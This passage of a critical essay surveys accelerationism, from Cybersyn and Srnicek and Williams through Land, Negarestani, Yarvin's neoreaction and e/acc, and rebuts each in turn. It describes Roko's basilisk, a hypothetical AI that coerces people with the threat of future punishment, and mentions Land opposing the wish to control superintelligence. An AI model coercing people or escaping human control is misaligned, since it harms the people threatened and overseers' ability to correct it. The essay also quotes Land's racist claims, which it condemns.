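They admired Cybersyn, which the British management expert Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile in the early 1970s. Factories sent figures such as output and absences by telex to a computer in Santiago, which checked them for unusual changes. If a cement works fell behind, its own managers heard first and had a set time to fix the problem before the alert went up a level. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to direct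 the lorries that were still running. The army overthrew Allende the following September, and the project ended.

Cybersyn suggests that a planning system can leave many decisions to people on the spot, but it is poor evidence that planning can accelerate anything. It alerted managers when a factory departed from its normal performance, which helps keep production steady, whereas Williams and Srnicek wanted to speed up invention. Capitalism does this through competition, which forces a pipe-maker to buy a boring machine once a rival has one, and they proposed no substitute for competition. They also did not discuss how much computation planning would require, though Shalizi had estimated a year earlier that computing a single Soviet plan would take a thousand years.

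Srnicek and Williams thought the left relied too much on marches, local assemblies and other "folk politics" that let people feel they had done something. They proposed bringing the media under popular control, uniting people in scattered and insecure jobs into a class that could act together, and building institutions to develop a new ideology. The model for these institutions was the Mont Pelerin Society, which Hayek founded in 1947 and whose members spent some thirty years working out ideas that Thatcher's government took up.

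They also defined democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or discussion, and accepted a role for secrecy and command. This definition is dangerous because a committee convinced that it was delivering self-mastery could ignore anyone who disagreed. The media theorist McKenzie Wark (2013), in *Critique of the Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, praised them for raising climate change by the second paragraph but found their manifesto rather old-fashioned in some ways.

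### "A wholly artificial distinction"

Land replied in 2017 that the project depended on "a wholly artificial distinction between capitalism and modernistic technological acceleration". In his view, nobody can keep the mill owner's steam engine as a technology while abolishing it as an investment. In a passage that Obsolete Capitalism (2017) reprints, he also called the programme "a new Leninism without the NEP". Lenin's New Economic Policy of 1921 let peasants and small traders sell for profit again after the economy had collapsed, and Land's gibe was that Williams and Srnicek wanted the planning without even that concession.

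*The Future is the Past* (2018), a communist critique published in Cosmonaut, agrees with Land that accelerationists cannot separate capitalism from technology and concludes that the left should give up accelerationism.

Capitalism and technology have been separable in practice, up to a point. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 after abolishing most private ownership, and the American government paid for the beginnings of the internet. But the Soviet Union lagged far behind in home computers, which became cheap in the West because firms competed to undercut one another. Public money and national ambition can evidently drive invention, but turning inventions into cheap goods has mostly needed competition. Land could deny that Soviet rockets are a counterexample only by falling back on his definition of capital as whatever accelerates society, and then calling the separation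 "artificial" would only restate that definition.

Srnicek and Williams's 2015 book *Inventing the Future* called for full automation, a shorter working week and a universal basic income, and largely avoided the word "accelerationism". The British Labour Party promised something similar in 2019, a 32-hour week within ten years, but lost the election heavily. By then other people were using the accelerationist label. Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, observes that accelerationism still looks like a left-wing movement only in the academic literature.

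### Giving and asking for reasons

Williams thought the political project needed a theory of reason. In an essay for the online art journal e-flux, he found one in the work of Ray Brassier and Reza Negarestani and called it "epistemic accelerationism", meaning the expansion of what people can know. Both men had started out close to Land. Brassier had co-edited Land's essays, and Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher, had written *Cyclonopedia* (2008) under Land's influence.

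Brassier and Negarestani broke with Land partly over freedom. Land wants capital to be free from interference, in the sense that a smoker is free if nobody stops her from smoking. They think she is freer when she decides to quit and keeps to her decision, because she is then following a rule she has reasons for instead of a craving.

Their account of reason comes from two American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. Sellars argued in 1956 that when we say somebody knows something, we are placing her claim in what he called the space of reasons, where people justify what they say, rather than just describing her state of mind. Brandom later compared conversation to a game in which each player keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to it.

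Suppose Anna picks a mushroom and says it is a field mushroom. Field mushrooms are safe to eat and have pink or brown gills, so she has also committed herself to saying that this one is safe and has gills of that color, and to denying that it is a death cap. If Ben asks how she knows, she owes him a reason, perhaps that she has picked hundreds in the same meadow. Ben then turns the mushroom over and finds white gills, like those of a death cap. Anna must now withdraw her claim or explain the gills. If she does neither, Ben should stop taking her word about mushrooms.

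A parrot that squawks "field mushroom" whenever it sees pink gills might be right more often than Anna. But it has not made a claim, because it doesn't accept that anything follows from the squawk and cannot take it back when Ben objects. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (2014), Negarestani calls the ability to play this game sapience, and distinguishes it from sentience, the ability to sense things and respond to them. Players can revise the rules as well as the claims. For example, the yellow stainer also has pinkish gills but makes people ill, so careful pickers have added a check for whether the flesh turns yellow when they bruise it.

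Negarestani complained that many Marxists answered every proposal with a ready-made question such as "who decides?" and proposed nothing themselves. He praised Williams and Srnicek for updating their commitments. He was right that a question is no substitute for a plan, but "who decides?" is a fair question about a plan that allows secrecy.

### Inhuman without being anti-human

Negarestani treats being human as a commitment of the same kind, with consequences that nobody sees at the start. For example, during the French Revolution, the National Assembly declared in 1789 that men are born free and equal in rights. Most of the deputies were not thinking of women or of enslaved people in the colonies. In 1791 Olympe de Gouges published a declaration of the rights of woman, and the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose in revolt. Anyone who still held to the 1789 declaration had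 to accept that it covered women and enslaved people or explain why it did not. Those who accepted this came to an idea of the human being that few of the deputies had held.

In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014), Negarestani borrows Michel Foucault's image of man as a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. In his version, reason is the wave that washes the face away, and people can draw another. He says that rational agency need not be personal or biological, and that after enough revisions people may wonder whether what remains should be called human. This is why he calls his view inhuman.

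Negarestani's inhumanism is not anti-human, because he doesn't want to get rid of people. In *The Inhuman*, Negarestani (2022) says that anti-humanism and traditional humanism both assume a fixed human nature, which traditional humanism reveres and anti-humanism wants to destroy. He thinks human nature was never fixed. Glass Bead's *inhumanism reason blackness feminism* recalls the discovery that the Sun does not revolve around the Earth. People lost a flattering picture of themselves, but they made the discovery using their own abilities, which they kept.

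On this view, general intelligence is reason revising itself. Negarestani holds that reasoning breaks down into simpler abilities that are not themselves reasoning, so a machine could acquire it step by step. Lê summarises a thought experiment from Negarestani's 2018 book *Intelligence and Spirit*. An automaton called Kanzi senses a grey shape moving near a black one, but does not know that it could be mistaken. It then learns to exchange sounds with two other automata that see the scene differently. When they contradict it, Kanzi has to distinguish how things look from how they are, and can then ask for reasons and revise its aims. A descendant of Kanzi could improve its own design, as Good's machine does, and also its idea of what counts as an improvement.

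Negarestani infers that people need not fear such a machine, because its ideals would be open to correction. This is too hopeful, since many people understand an argument and still refuse to act on it. His definition also has trouble with newborn babies, who cannot give reasons, so our duty to look after them must come from something else.

### Brassier's Prometheus

Mackay and Avanessian's anthology includes Brassier's "Prometheanism", an essay developed from a 2013 talk in New York. Brassier uses the name of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods in Greek myth, for the view that nobody has grounds for limiting in advance how far people may remake themselves and their world.

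Brassier's main opponent is the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who fears that technologies such as genetic engineering will upset a balance between what people make and what they are given, including birth, suffering and death. Brassier replies that people would be obliged to respect such a balance only if someone had set it. If a god did, Dupuy's argument depends on theology, and if nobody did, the line between the made and the given only marks what people haven't yet learned to change. Surgeons moved that line when they adopted ether in the 1840s, although some doctors objected that pain was useful.

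This is a good answer to anyone who thinks nature itself is sacred, but it doesn't show that a particular change is wise. Dupuy could object that parents who alter their children's genes may pass a mistake to every later generation. Brassier's principle rules out only limits people set beforehand, so he would have to argue that case on its merits.

Land, like Brassier, has little respect for the given human form. According to e-flux, Brassier objects that Land treats thought as one more difference within reality. A force can be strong or weak but not true or false, so if Land's theory is just another force, he can hope that it excites people but cannot say that it is true.

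### What selection cannot justify

Negarestani returned to Land in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, which the online journal Triple Ampersand published in December 2025. He warns at the start that he will not be polite. Apart from the insults, he argues that Land keeps confusing what wins with what is right.

Suppose white-gilled mushrooms kill any villager who eats them. After a few generations, nobody in the village eats them. Some villagers know the mushrooms are poisonous, while others avoid them because they believe the dead own them. Selection explains why the second group is still alive, but it doesn't make their belief true.

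Negarestani adds a distinction between being selected and being selected *for*, which he takes from Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini's work on Darwin. If the family that first avoided the mushrooms had red hair, many survivors will have red hair too, though it protected nobody. Likewise, the companies that survive a price war may be the cleverest, or they may have had a rich parent company or a friendly minister. Land tends to treat success as evidence of intelligence without checking what caused it. People also set many of the conditions for selection, as legislators do when they rewrite bankruptcy law.

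Negarestani writes, "Price is a signal, not a reason." In 1789 the price of sugar from Saint-Domingue, the largest producer in the Caribbean, reflected what planters spent on buying and feeding enslaved workers, and merchants could use it as accurate information about where to buy. It gave the workers no reason to accept their condition, and their objections did not count. This is what Negarestani means when he warns that once people treat price as an oracle, "coercion starts passing for information".

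Negarestani holds that whatever claims authority over people must let them examine, challenge and correct it, though he does not mean that everyone should vote on everything. A judge, for example, gives reasons for a decision, and the loser can usually appeal, but a baker bankrupted by the market gets neither a reason nor an appeal. Williams and Srnicek would have done better to define democracy this way than as "collective self-mastery". Negarestani applies the principle to machines too, arguing that people should not obey a system that cannot be questioned, or treat a machine that can bind itself by reasons as a tool.

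Hayek would have answered that prices involve no claim to authority, since he thought it made no sense to call a market's results just or unjust. So the argument about authority works against Land only where he goes further than Hayek and treats success as a judgment that nobody may criticise. Land does go further, writing, according to Negarestani, that capitalism is in operation when there is nothing to discuss.

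Negarestani is less fair to Land's readers. He complains that Land dismisses every objection as a symptom, but he treats agreement with Land the same way when he attributes Land's popularity on the left to exhaustion and a hunger for sensation.

### "Only time will tell"

Lê had defended Land in 2019, in his reply to Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit*. He accuses Negarestani of treating human intelligence, which works through language and society, as the only kind. He also argues that people who reason together can always be biased or mistaken, and that their agreement is only shared opinion unless the facts constrain it.

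Negarestani and Land both describe games without a referee. Negarestani's game is argument, in which any conclusion may be reopened. Land's is Bitcoin, which produces binding decisions whether or not the players agree. Lê prefers Land's game, but its decisions concern only payments in Bitcoin and would not show whether Anna's mushroom was safe.

Lê's argument is stronger when he insists on an outside test. Anna could persuade Ben and everyone else that her mushroom was harmless, and the poison would still kill them. Negarestani agrees that there is always more to reality than our theories capture, and he counts repeating an experiment among the practices of reason. But the deaths alone would not show what caused them. People who have survived death caps often say the mushrooms tasted good, and the first symptoms usually take at least six hours to appear. A family that ate them with fish might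 blame the fish. Unless somebody compares cases and rules out the fish, the deaths change who is left in the village without correcting the mistaken belief.

Lê also points to neural networks, in which intelligent behaviour comes from many simple linked units rather than explicit rules. This looks stronger now than in 2019, because language models learned to argue without anyone programming the rules of argument. But they learned from an enormous record of people giving and asking for reasons, which also fits Negarestani's account. *A Darkness unto Itself*, a more recent essay in Triple Ampersand, still uses the account in *Intelligence and Spirit* as a criterion of rational agency but no longer as a forecast, because present systems are becoming more capable without becoming rational in that sense.

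Both sides assume part of what they need to prove. Lê calls the market and Bitcoin superior to human reason. If he means that they win, his claim is circular. If he means that they are better at finding the truth, he has to give reasons for thinking so, which is the practice he wanted to leave. He ends by saying that neither side can judge the matter and "Only time will tell". We may learn in time who survives, but Negarestani and Land disagree about whether survival would settle the question.

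Negarestani writes that intelligence nobody can make intelligible "is not intelligence", which decides the question by definition. If a system out-planned and outcompeted every human organisation, refusing to call it intelligent would not slow it down. Negarestani argues well that such a system would have no right to rule, but he does not show that it could not come to rule. He also holds that only reason can assess reason. This is circular, but the circle seems hard to avoid, since anyone who asks for a reason to trust reason already relies on it. Lê relies on it too, because he argues for his view, but a company could build the machine without arguing for anything. Stopping the company would take political power, which Williams and Srnicek at least had a plan for winning.

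## Neoreaction and its ties to rationalist and AI risk circles

Land would rather nobody had that kind of political power. In 2012 he took up the ideas of Curtis Yarvin, a Californian programmer who had blogged since 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin wanted to abolish democracy and run countries as companies. Some of his early readers were rationalists, members of a community that grew up around Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, two blogs about clear thinking. This community did much to start the field of AI safety. It has no connection with Negarestani's rationalist inhumanism.

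### The state as a company

Yarvin began as a libertarian who admired Mises. He came to think that no constitution can keep a government small, because somebody has to interpret it and whoever does holds the power. He concluded that America's real rulers were its universities and newspapers, along with the officials who follow their lead, and he named them the Cathedral. In his account, nobody directs it. Professors and journalists agree because they have inherited a creed from the Puritans who settled New England, and the creed spreads because it keeps giving the state more to do. He compares the creed to malaria and the state to the mosquito that carries it.

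American professors lean heavily to the left, but that doesn't make them a government. Yarvin and Land also hold that the state can only grow under democracy, but Sweden's public spending fell under elected governments from about two-thirds of national income in 1993 to about half in 2018.

Yarvin calls his replacement neocameralism, after the officials who managed the finances of eighteenth-century Prussia. Under it, a state is a company that owns a country. Its shareholders elect a board, the board hires a chief executive, and the residents are customers without a vote. Xenogothic's *Centrism and the Business Ontology of Patchwork* (2018) quotes Yarvin describing this as a modified version of monarchy. Land's summary is "No voice, free exit". The terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who used "voice" for complaining and voting, and "exit" for leaving. Yarvin hoped for a "patchwork"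 of many small sovereign companies, so that unhappy residents could easily move.

Suppose a resident pays her state £20,000 a year, and a neighbouring state offers the same services for £15,000. If moving costs her £10,000, she recovers that in two years. Another resident would have to sell his house at a loss and leave his elderly mother. He puts the total loss at £100,000, so he would need twenty years, and the state can overcharge him far more than her. Exit therefore gives more protection to people who can leave easily, and the most to money, which is easier to move than people.

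Yarvin recognised in 2008 that a state run for profit would have no use for residents who cost more than they pay. He joked about turning them into fuel for buses, then proposed sealing them in cells with virtual reality as a humane alternative to killing them.

Leaving also requires another country that will let you in. Yarvin named Hong Kong as one of the places closest to his ideal, well run and without meaningful democracy. When Beijing imposed a security law there in 2020, residents had never had the votes to defend the good government they were losing. More than 150,000 people then left for Britain, which they could do only because the British government had offered them visas.

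Courts can force an ordinary company's managers to obey its shareholders, but no court has authority over a sovereign company. Yarvin proposed putting cryptographic locks on the weapons so that the board could disable them if the chief executive rebelled. Anomaly UK's *Checked Power* (2016) largely defends his scheme but concedes that shareholder control depends absolutely on these locks. Whoever maintains the locks would then be a target for bribery. As vincentl3 recalls, early commenters on Yarvin's blog, notably Nick Szabo, a pioneer of digital contracts, objected that rulers have quite different incentives from managers. Yarvin eventually stopped replying to comments.

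### Why Land's theory led him there

Land's *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) appeared in ten instalments on the blog of a Shanghai magazine. Land describes modern history as an S-curve, in which industry and science feed their own growth until voters and interest groups learn to take the proceeds and the growth levels off. In this account, "democracy consumes progress" by weakening the feedback that drives growth.

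Land borrows the mechanism from Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a libertarian economist who compared a king to an owner and an elected politician to a temporary caretaker. Suppose a public forest would fetch £1 million as timber today or earn £100,000 a year for ever. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth £2 million to a king, so he keeps the trees. A minister with four years in office can expect only £400,000 from them, so he cuts them down.

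But a minister doesn't pocket the money, and his party usually wants to win again. Kings also had reasons to be short-sighted, such as wars, and they often refused to pay their debts. The English government paid about 14% on long-term loans in the early 1690s, soon after Parliament took control of the public finances from the Crown, and about 3% by the 1730s. Few people could vote for that Parliament, so it was not a democracy, but lenders trusted it more than they had trusted kings.

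Land also argues that democracy hides the consequences of bad decisions. His example is Greece, which borrowed at close to German interest rates after it joined the euro and so had no warning that it was spending too much. But the warning should have come from lenders, and private investors had set those low rates.

A patchwork of competing cities would remove political restraints on capitalism. If one city taxed a chip company or banned its research, the company could move to another. The patchwork would deliberately recreate the rivalry between northern Italian cities that, in Land's view, let capitalism escape. Bauer and Tomažin (2017) took the title of their interview with him, *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation*, from his words.

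Much of neoreaction's politics does not follow from this theory. A chief executive with absolute power could ban a technology more easily than a parliament could, and Land thinks imperial China held capitalism back for centuries. On his account, capital benefits when nobody controls the whole territory, however each part chooses its rulers. Land partly saw this. "Rulers of any kind? Not so much," he wrote in a 2013 blog post that Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* quotes.

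He also praises East Asian cities where women can walk safely at night. That is an excellent reason to prefer one government to another, but it depends on valuing human welfare, and a theory in which people are capital's temporary host gives no grounds for doing so.

Land argues that democracy slows growth. His evidence is a table that gives "authoritarian capitalism" growth of 5–10% a year and social democracy 0–3%, but this mostly compares poor countries, which can grow quickly by copying richer ones, with rich countries that have nobody to copy. The economist Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues compared countries before and after they became democracies, and estimated in 2019 that democracy made them about 20% richer after twenty-five years.

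Land uses the Cathedral much as he used the Human Security System in the 1990s. In another 2013 post, he defined the Cathedral as whatever would be needed to prevent a technological singularity. This definition makes it impossible to disprove that the Cathedral is holding capital back, because anything that didn't would not count as the Cathedral.

### Race

Six of the ten instalments are largely about race, and they are racist. Land writes that stereotypes generally have "high statistical truth-value". He suggests that heredity may partly explain why East Asian cities are safe and parts of American cities are not. He is sympathetic to John Derbyshire, a columnist whom *National Review* dropped in 2012 for publishing advice to his children to keep away from black people. Like Yarvin, Land treats the belief that races have equal abilities as a religious dogma that scientists are afraid to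 question.

Around 85% of human genetic variation lies within any one population. A difference in average test scores between groups does not show that genes cause it, since the groups also differ in wealth, schooling and how others treat them.

Land rejects white nationalism, though not on egalitarian grounds. He thinks "identity politics is for losers", and expects genetic engineering to change people so much that nobody's grandchildren will look like them. In autumn 2014 he described what he called "hyper-racism" in a blog post, which the far-right site Alternative Right reposted that October. He predicted that successful people of every race would marry one another until their descendants became a separate species. The rest would be "genetic refuse", in the phrase VICE quotes. The campaign group Shut Down LD50 called his ideas a dressed-up form of eugenics, in a post that the art forum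 e-flux Conversations excerpted.

The prediction is poor biology, because even a little intermarriage usually keeps two populations from separating into species, and plenty of rich people marry poorer ones. It is also hard to reconcile with Land's own theory, because if machines are about to surpass everyone, it hardly matters which humans have the cleverest children. In the 1980s he hoped trade would dissolve races altogether.

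Land lost much of his standing among artists and academics because of his racism. In summer 2016 he took part in a series of talks by far-right speakers at LD50, a small London gallery. ArtReview's *The strange case of the ‘alt-right’ art gallery* (2017) describes the outcry when the art world noticed the following February. In March 2017 the New Centre for Research & Practice, where he taught online courses, ended its relationship with him over tweets about Muslims and immigrants, according to TripleAmpersand's *Nick Land*. Brassier told the *Guardian* that year that his old teacher had ended up with standard reactionary opinions.

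### The documented ties

Yarvin commented on the blog Overcoming Bias in its early years, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were its main writers. Hanson had proposed "futarchy", in which voters choose a measure of national welfare and betting markets choose the policies. If traders bet that welfare will be higher with a carbon tax than without one, the tax becomes law. Yarvin attacked the idea on his own blog, and they debated it in person in January 2010. Yarvin argued that rich people could manipulate the bets, and Hanson replied that manipulators would lose money to better-informed traders. Both thought markets could process information that officials lack, but they disagreed about who should make the decisions. Land also quotes Hanson in *The Dark Enlightenment* on how the industrial revolution, rather than politics, made people better off.

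Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, and its users regularly surveyed themselves. In 2012, 30 of 1,195 respondents (2.5%) called themselves reactionaries. In 2016, 28 of 3,060 (0.9%) chose "neoreactionary". These surveys counted only people who chose to answer, and by 2016 many neoreactionaries had moved to their own blogs. But even if their true share was three times as large, they would still have been a small minority.

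A few people belonged to both camps. Michael Anissimov had handled publicity for Yudkowsky's research institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2013 he helped start a neoreactionary blog called More Right, a play on LessWrong. Patri Friedman, whom Land quotes on free exit, wrote for LessWrong and founded an institute to build floating cities.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, put money into all of these circles. He gave Friedman's institute $500,000 in 2008 and Yudkowsky's about $1.6 million over several years. His venture capital firm also invested in Tlon, a software company that Yarvin co-founded in 2013. In April 2009 Thiel wrote in the online journal Cato Unbound, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible". Yarvin claimed in a private email, which BuzzFeed published in 2017, that Thiel was "fully enlightened". *On the Unhappy Consciousness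 of Neoreactionaries*, published in e-flux, portrays Thiel as a king with Yarvin and Land as his knights. The Tlon investment links Thiel to Yarvin, but nobody has shown that Thiel paid Land anything.

The groups also share a horror story. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a benevolent future AI that wishes it had been built sooner, because it could then have saved more lives. Such an AI might punish anyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. People who foresaw the threat would start helping now, so the threat would benefit the AI before the AI existed. Anyone who has never heard the argument is safe, so readers named it after the basilisk, a monster that kills those who look at it.

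The argument is flawed. Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot change what they did, so it has a reason to carry out the threat only if it has already committed itself to doing so. It has a reason to commit itself only if people would give in, and people can remove that reason by resolving to ignore such threats. Yudkowsky did not accept the argument, but he deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject for years, which made it famous.

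Land wrote about the basilisk on his blog, and it resembles his own story of a future intelligence that recruits people in the present. In both stories, any effect on the present comes from what people believe now. *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, by the critic Elizabeth Sandifer (Eruditorum Press), focuses on Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land. The musician Grimes, who was a guest at Land's party in San Francisco, put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 video. The story has spread widely, but people can enjoy it without agreeing with Yudkowsky or Land.

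### Contact and influence

Yudkowsky disavowed the neoreactionaries in a November 2013 comment on a TechCrunch article about them, writing that More Right was not an offshoot of LessWrong and that his community explicitly favoured the Enlightenment. His aim was also the opposite of Land's, since Yudkowsky wanted to build AI that would serve human values.

Scott Alexander, the most widely read rationalist blogger, thought neoreaction was wrong but worth answering. In March 2013 he summarized its arguments at length, as persuasively as he could, and that October he published a much longer rebuttal, the "Anti-Reactionary FAQ". He argued that crime and war had declined over the centuries in which kings lost power, and that kings often had to fight for their thrones. He also asked readers to compare South Korea with North Korea, whose hereditary ruler has absolute power.

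Alexander took some of the other side's questions seriously too. Cave Complex's *Patchwork, A Reader* places Alexander's 2014 essay "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism" alongside Yarvin's "Patchwork" and Thiel's Cato Unbound essay. Alexander also imagined many small communities with different laws, but he added a central government to guarantee that anyone could leave and that children learned about the alternatives. This fills the largest gap in the patchwork but brings back a power above the small states.

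There is a reasonable case that neoreaction influenced rationalists. Rationalists prided themselves on discussing any idea calmly, which gave Yarvin an attentive audience he would not have found in a newspaper. In 2021 a former acquaintance of Alexander's published what he said was a 2014 email from Alexander. Its writer called neoreactionary work mostly garbage with some gold in it, and thought claims about genetic differences between groups were probably partly right. If the email is genuine, Alexander, neoreaction's leading critic, saw some merit in its ideas.

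However, Yarvin had formed his main ideas from Mises, Hoppe and the Victorian historian Thomas Carlyle, and debate between him and the rationalists does not imply agreement. The institute's technical work on AI does not depend on his politics. Thiel, who helped fund the AI safety movement, no longer agrees with it, and Compact reports that his recent lectures on the Antichrist treat the pursuit of safety as the real danger. The evidence supports a small overlap of people and one shared funder. Ideas about AI seem to have travelled mostly from the rationalists to Land, who adopted their theories of superintelligence but argued against their wish to control it.

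### Washington and Silicon Valley, 2025–26

Journalists credited Land with influence in Washington long before the recent wave of articles. A former student of Land's wrote in Prospect's *Nick Land* (2017) that he was among the bloggers who informed the worldview of Steve Bannon, then Donald Trump's chief strategist. In autumn 2025 the podcaster Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson's large audience that Land was "huge in Silicon Valley" and that engineers were building demons. Spike notes that *Tablet*, a Jewish magazine, did not mention Land's antisemitism when it called him the most important name in Silicon Valley that readers had never heard of.

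There is direct evidence that some investors read Land. Sobchak reports in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* that Marc Andreessen, who advises the White House, lists Land as a "patron saint". Andreessen's firm discussed Land on its podcast in October 2025, describing him on the episode page as "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher" (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring the Situation #3*). But nobody has identified a government decision that Land's writing caused. Land told Compact that he had "no idea" how far his influence went and was not in regular contact with anyone in the industry.

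The evidence for Yarvin's influence is stronger. J. D. Vance, now vice-president, named him approvingly in a 2021 podcast while arguing that Trump should replace much of the civil service, and Thiel spent $15 million on Vance's election to the Senate. The federal government shed roughly 300,000 workers in 2025, which recalls Yarvin's 2012 slogan "Retire All Government Employees". But Republicans had promised to shrink the civil service since Ronald Reagan, so the resemblance doesn't show that the policy came from Yarvin.

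Trump's government has also done little of what Yarvin proposed in his early theory. There are no shareholders, board or patchwork. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Alexander accuses Yarvin of using his old speculation about well-designed autocracies to excuse one that has none of the safeguards. Land had told neoreactionaries to give up on winning elections, but their allies came to power by winning one. He told Compact that Trump's return had sent him "back to the drawing board".

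Land and Yarvin first met in February 2026, at the San Francisco party. According to VICE, Yarvin did most of the talking and Land mostly nodded. An audience member asked whether they still believed an old neoreactionary saying that society always drifts to the left. Land replied that he did not believe it and had never said it, while Yarvin thought it was mostly true. Land nevertheless called Yarvin's model of government "completely unsurpassed" and said he would love to see the world break up into microstates, though he did not think anyone expected that soon.

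## Effective accelerationism: the techno-capital machine made friendly

Yarvin and Land wanted to replace democratic government, whereas effective accelerationists mostly want governments to leave the technology industry alone. The movement's founders think physics supports their position.

In May 2022 four pseudonymous Twitter users announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in a newsletter. The best known called himself Beff Jezos, after Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name mocks effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of whom give money or their careers to preventing an AI catastrophe. Verdon admitted that the announcement was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.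 In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation, he recalls that he and his friends bonded over attacking effective altruists and AI safety.

That July, Verdon and an associate who used the name bayeslord made the serious argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They begin with the idea that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into waste heat. In their account, life copies itself because copies capture more energy, and intelligence helps living things find new sources of it. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources to the most useful of them, so Verdon and bayeslord call it "a form of intelligence", and they credit Land with the same view in a footnote. They conclude that people should let the whole system adapt by itself and help it toward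 a "technocapital singularity".

### From molecules to markets

The first step comes from Jeremy England, an American physicist who proposed dissipative adaptation in the mid-2010s. Warm water can jostle a clump of molecules into a new shape and easily jostle it back. Under a light, the clump may absorb enough energy to cross a barrier it would otherwise hardly ever cross, then release that energy into the water as heat. To return the same way, it would have to collect the heat again, which almost never happens. Changes that absorb and shed a lot of energy therefore tend to last, and after many of them the clump may look designed to absorb that light.

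Suppose the clump could end up in shape A or shape B. If each route always releases the same amount of heat, England's result reduces to

P(A)/P(B) = R(A)/R(B) × e^((Q_A − Q_B)/kT)

P is the chance of reaching a shape from the starting point in a given time, and R is the chance of going back when the light's changes run in reverse. Q is the heat released on the way, and kT is roughly the energy a molecule has from warmth alone. If the route to A releases 10 kT more heat than the route to B, the last factor favours A by about 22,000 to 1. This is what Verdon and bayeslord mean when they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures that capture more energy.

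But the formula also depends on how often the clump returns from each shape. If A lies behind such a high barrier that the clump returns from A a million times less often than from B, it is still about 45 times likelier to end up as B. A similar barrier has kept many diamonds from turning into graphite for over a billion years, even though the change would release heat. The formula counts the heat released on the way to a shape, not how fast the finished shape burns fuel. In 2021 England and his colleagues reported in *Science* that a swarm of small flapping robots settled into the patterns of movement in which they knocked one another about least erratically, which is a different rule from capturing ever more energy.

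England's result does not rank civilisations either. The Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight and absorbs about 70% of it, while humanity uses about 20 terawatts. Painting enough desert black to raise the absorbed share to 71% would turn another 1,740 terawatts into heat, nearly ninety times everything people use. A measure that counts only waste heat would therefore score the paint above all human activity. Verdon avoids this by writing that a civilisation converts energy into "utility", but thermodynamics has no such quantity. He also likes the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, which sorts civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Kardashev used it to consider how strong a radio signal aliens could send, and it does not measure how well they live.

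The step from biology to markets relies on R. A. Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Suppose two firms have equal sales, and one grows 10% a year while the other doesn't grow. Average growth is 5%. After a year the faster firm has 52.4% of sales, so average growth rises to 5.24%. Verdon and bayeslord infer that regulators slow progress by suppressing variety. But after fifty years the faster firm has more than 99% of sales, and average growth can hardly rise further. Competition reduces the variety it depends on, and new variety has to come from new firms, which a monopolist can shut out. The American government made room for more competitors when it broke up the telephone company AT&T in 1984.

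They also argue that an economy is too chaotic for officials to steer with any model a person could understand. That is a good objection to detailed plans, and Hayek argued it better. But a rule can work without predicting much. Governments removed lead from petrol without a model of the whole economy, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast.

Even if the physics and economics were right, they would describe a tendency and give no reason to help it along. A reader of the *Notes* asked what we would think of a doctor who refused to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wanted her nutrients for younger living things. A commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports that supporters reply that anyone who fights the universe will lose. Like Land, they shift the question from whether growth is good to whether anyone can stop it. Their reply also makes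 the movement pointless, since growth that is certain doesn't need a campaign. If growth does need one, then people could also stop it.

Verdon applies the same standard to charity. Mother Jones quotes his view that donations are a waste because a charity, unlike a company, is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism". But a charity can stop growing because it has succeeded, as when a vaccination campaign wipes out a disease.

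### "The most pro-human thing there is"

Marc Andreessen helped write the first popular web browser and now invests in technology companies through his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In October 2023 he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which ends with a list of "patron saints" headed by @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. The list also includes Hayek, Mises, Land and the fictional character John Galt. Andreessen argues from economics in the manifesto and leaves out thermodynamics, although he discussed it later in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (2025).

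Andreessen's techno-capital machine, a term he credits to Land, is a loop. Specialisation and new tools make goods cheaper. Cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on new things, and entrepreneurs hire people and machines to make them. Andreessen says this loop can continue forever because human wants are endless. He says the machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is" and gives two main reasons.

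The first is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic by fifty to one. The estimate is good evidence that competition passes most gains on to buyers, but it is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century. It also leaves out harm to bystanders, such as the children poisoned by the leaded petrol that made drivers' engines run more smoothly.

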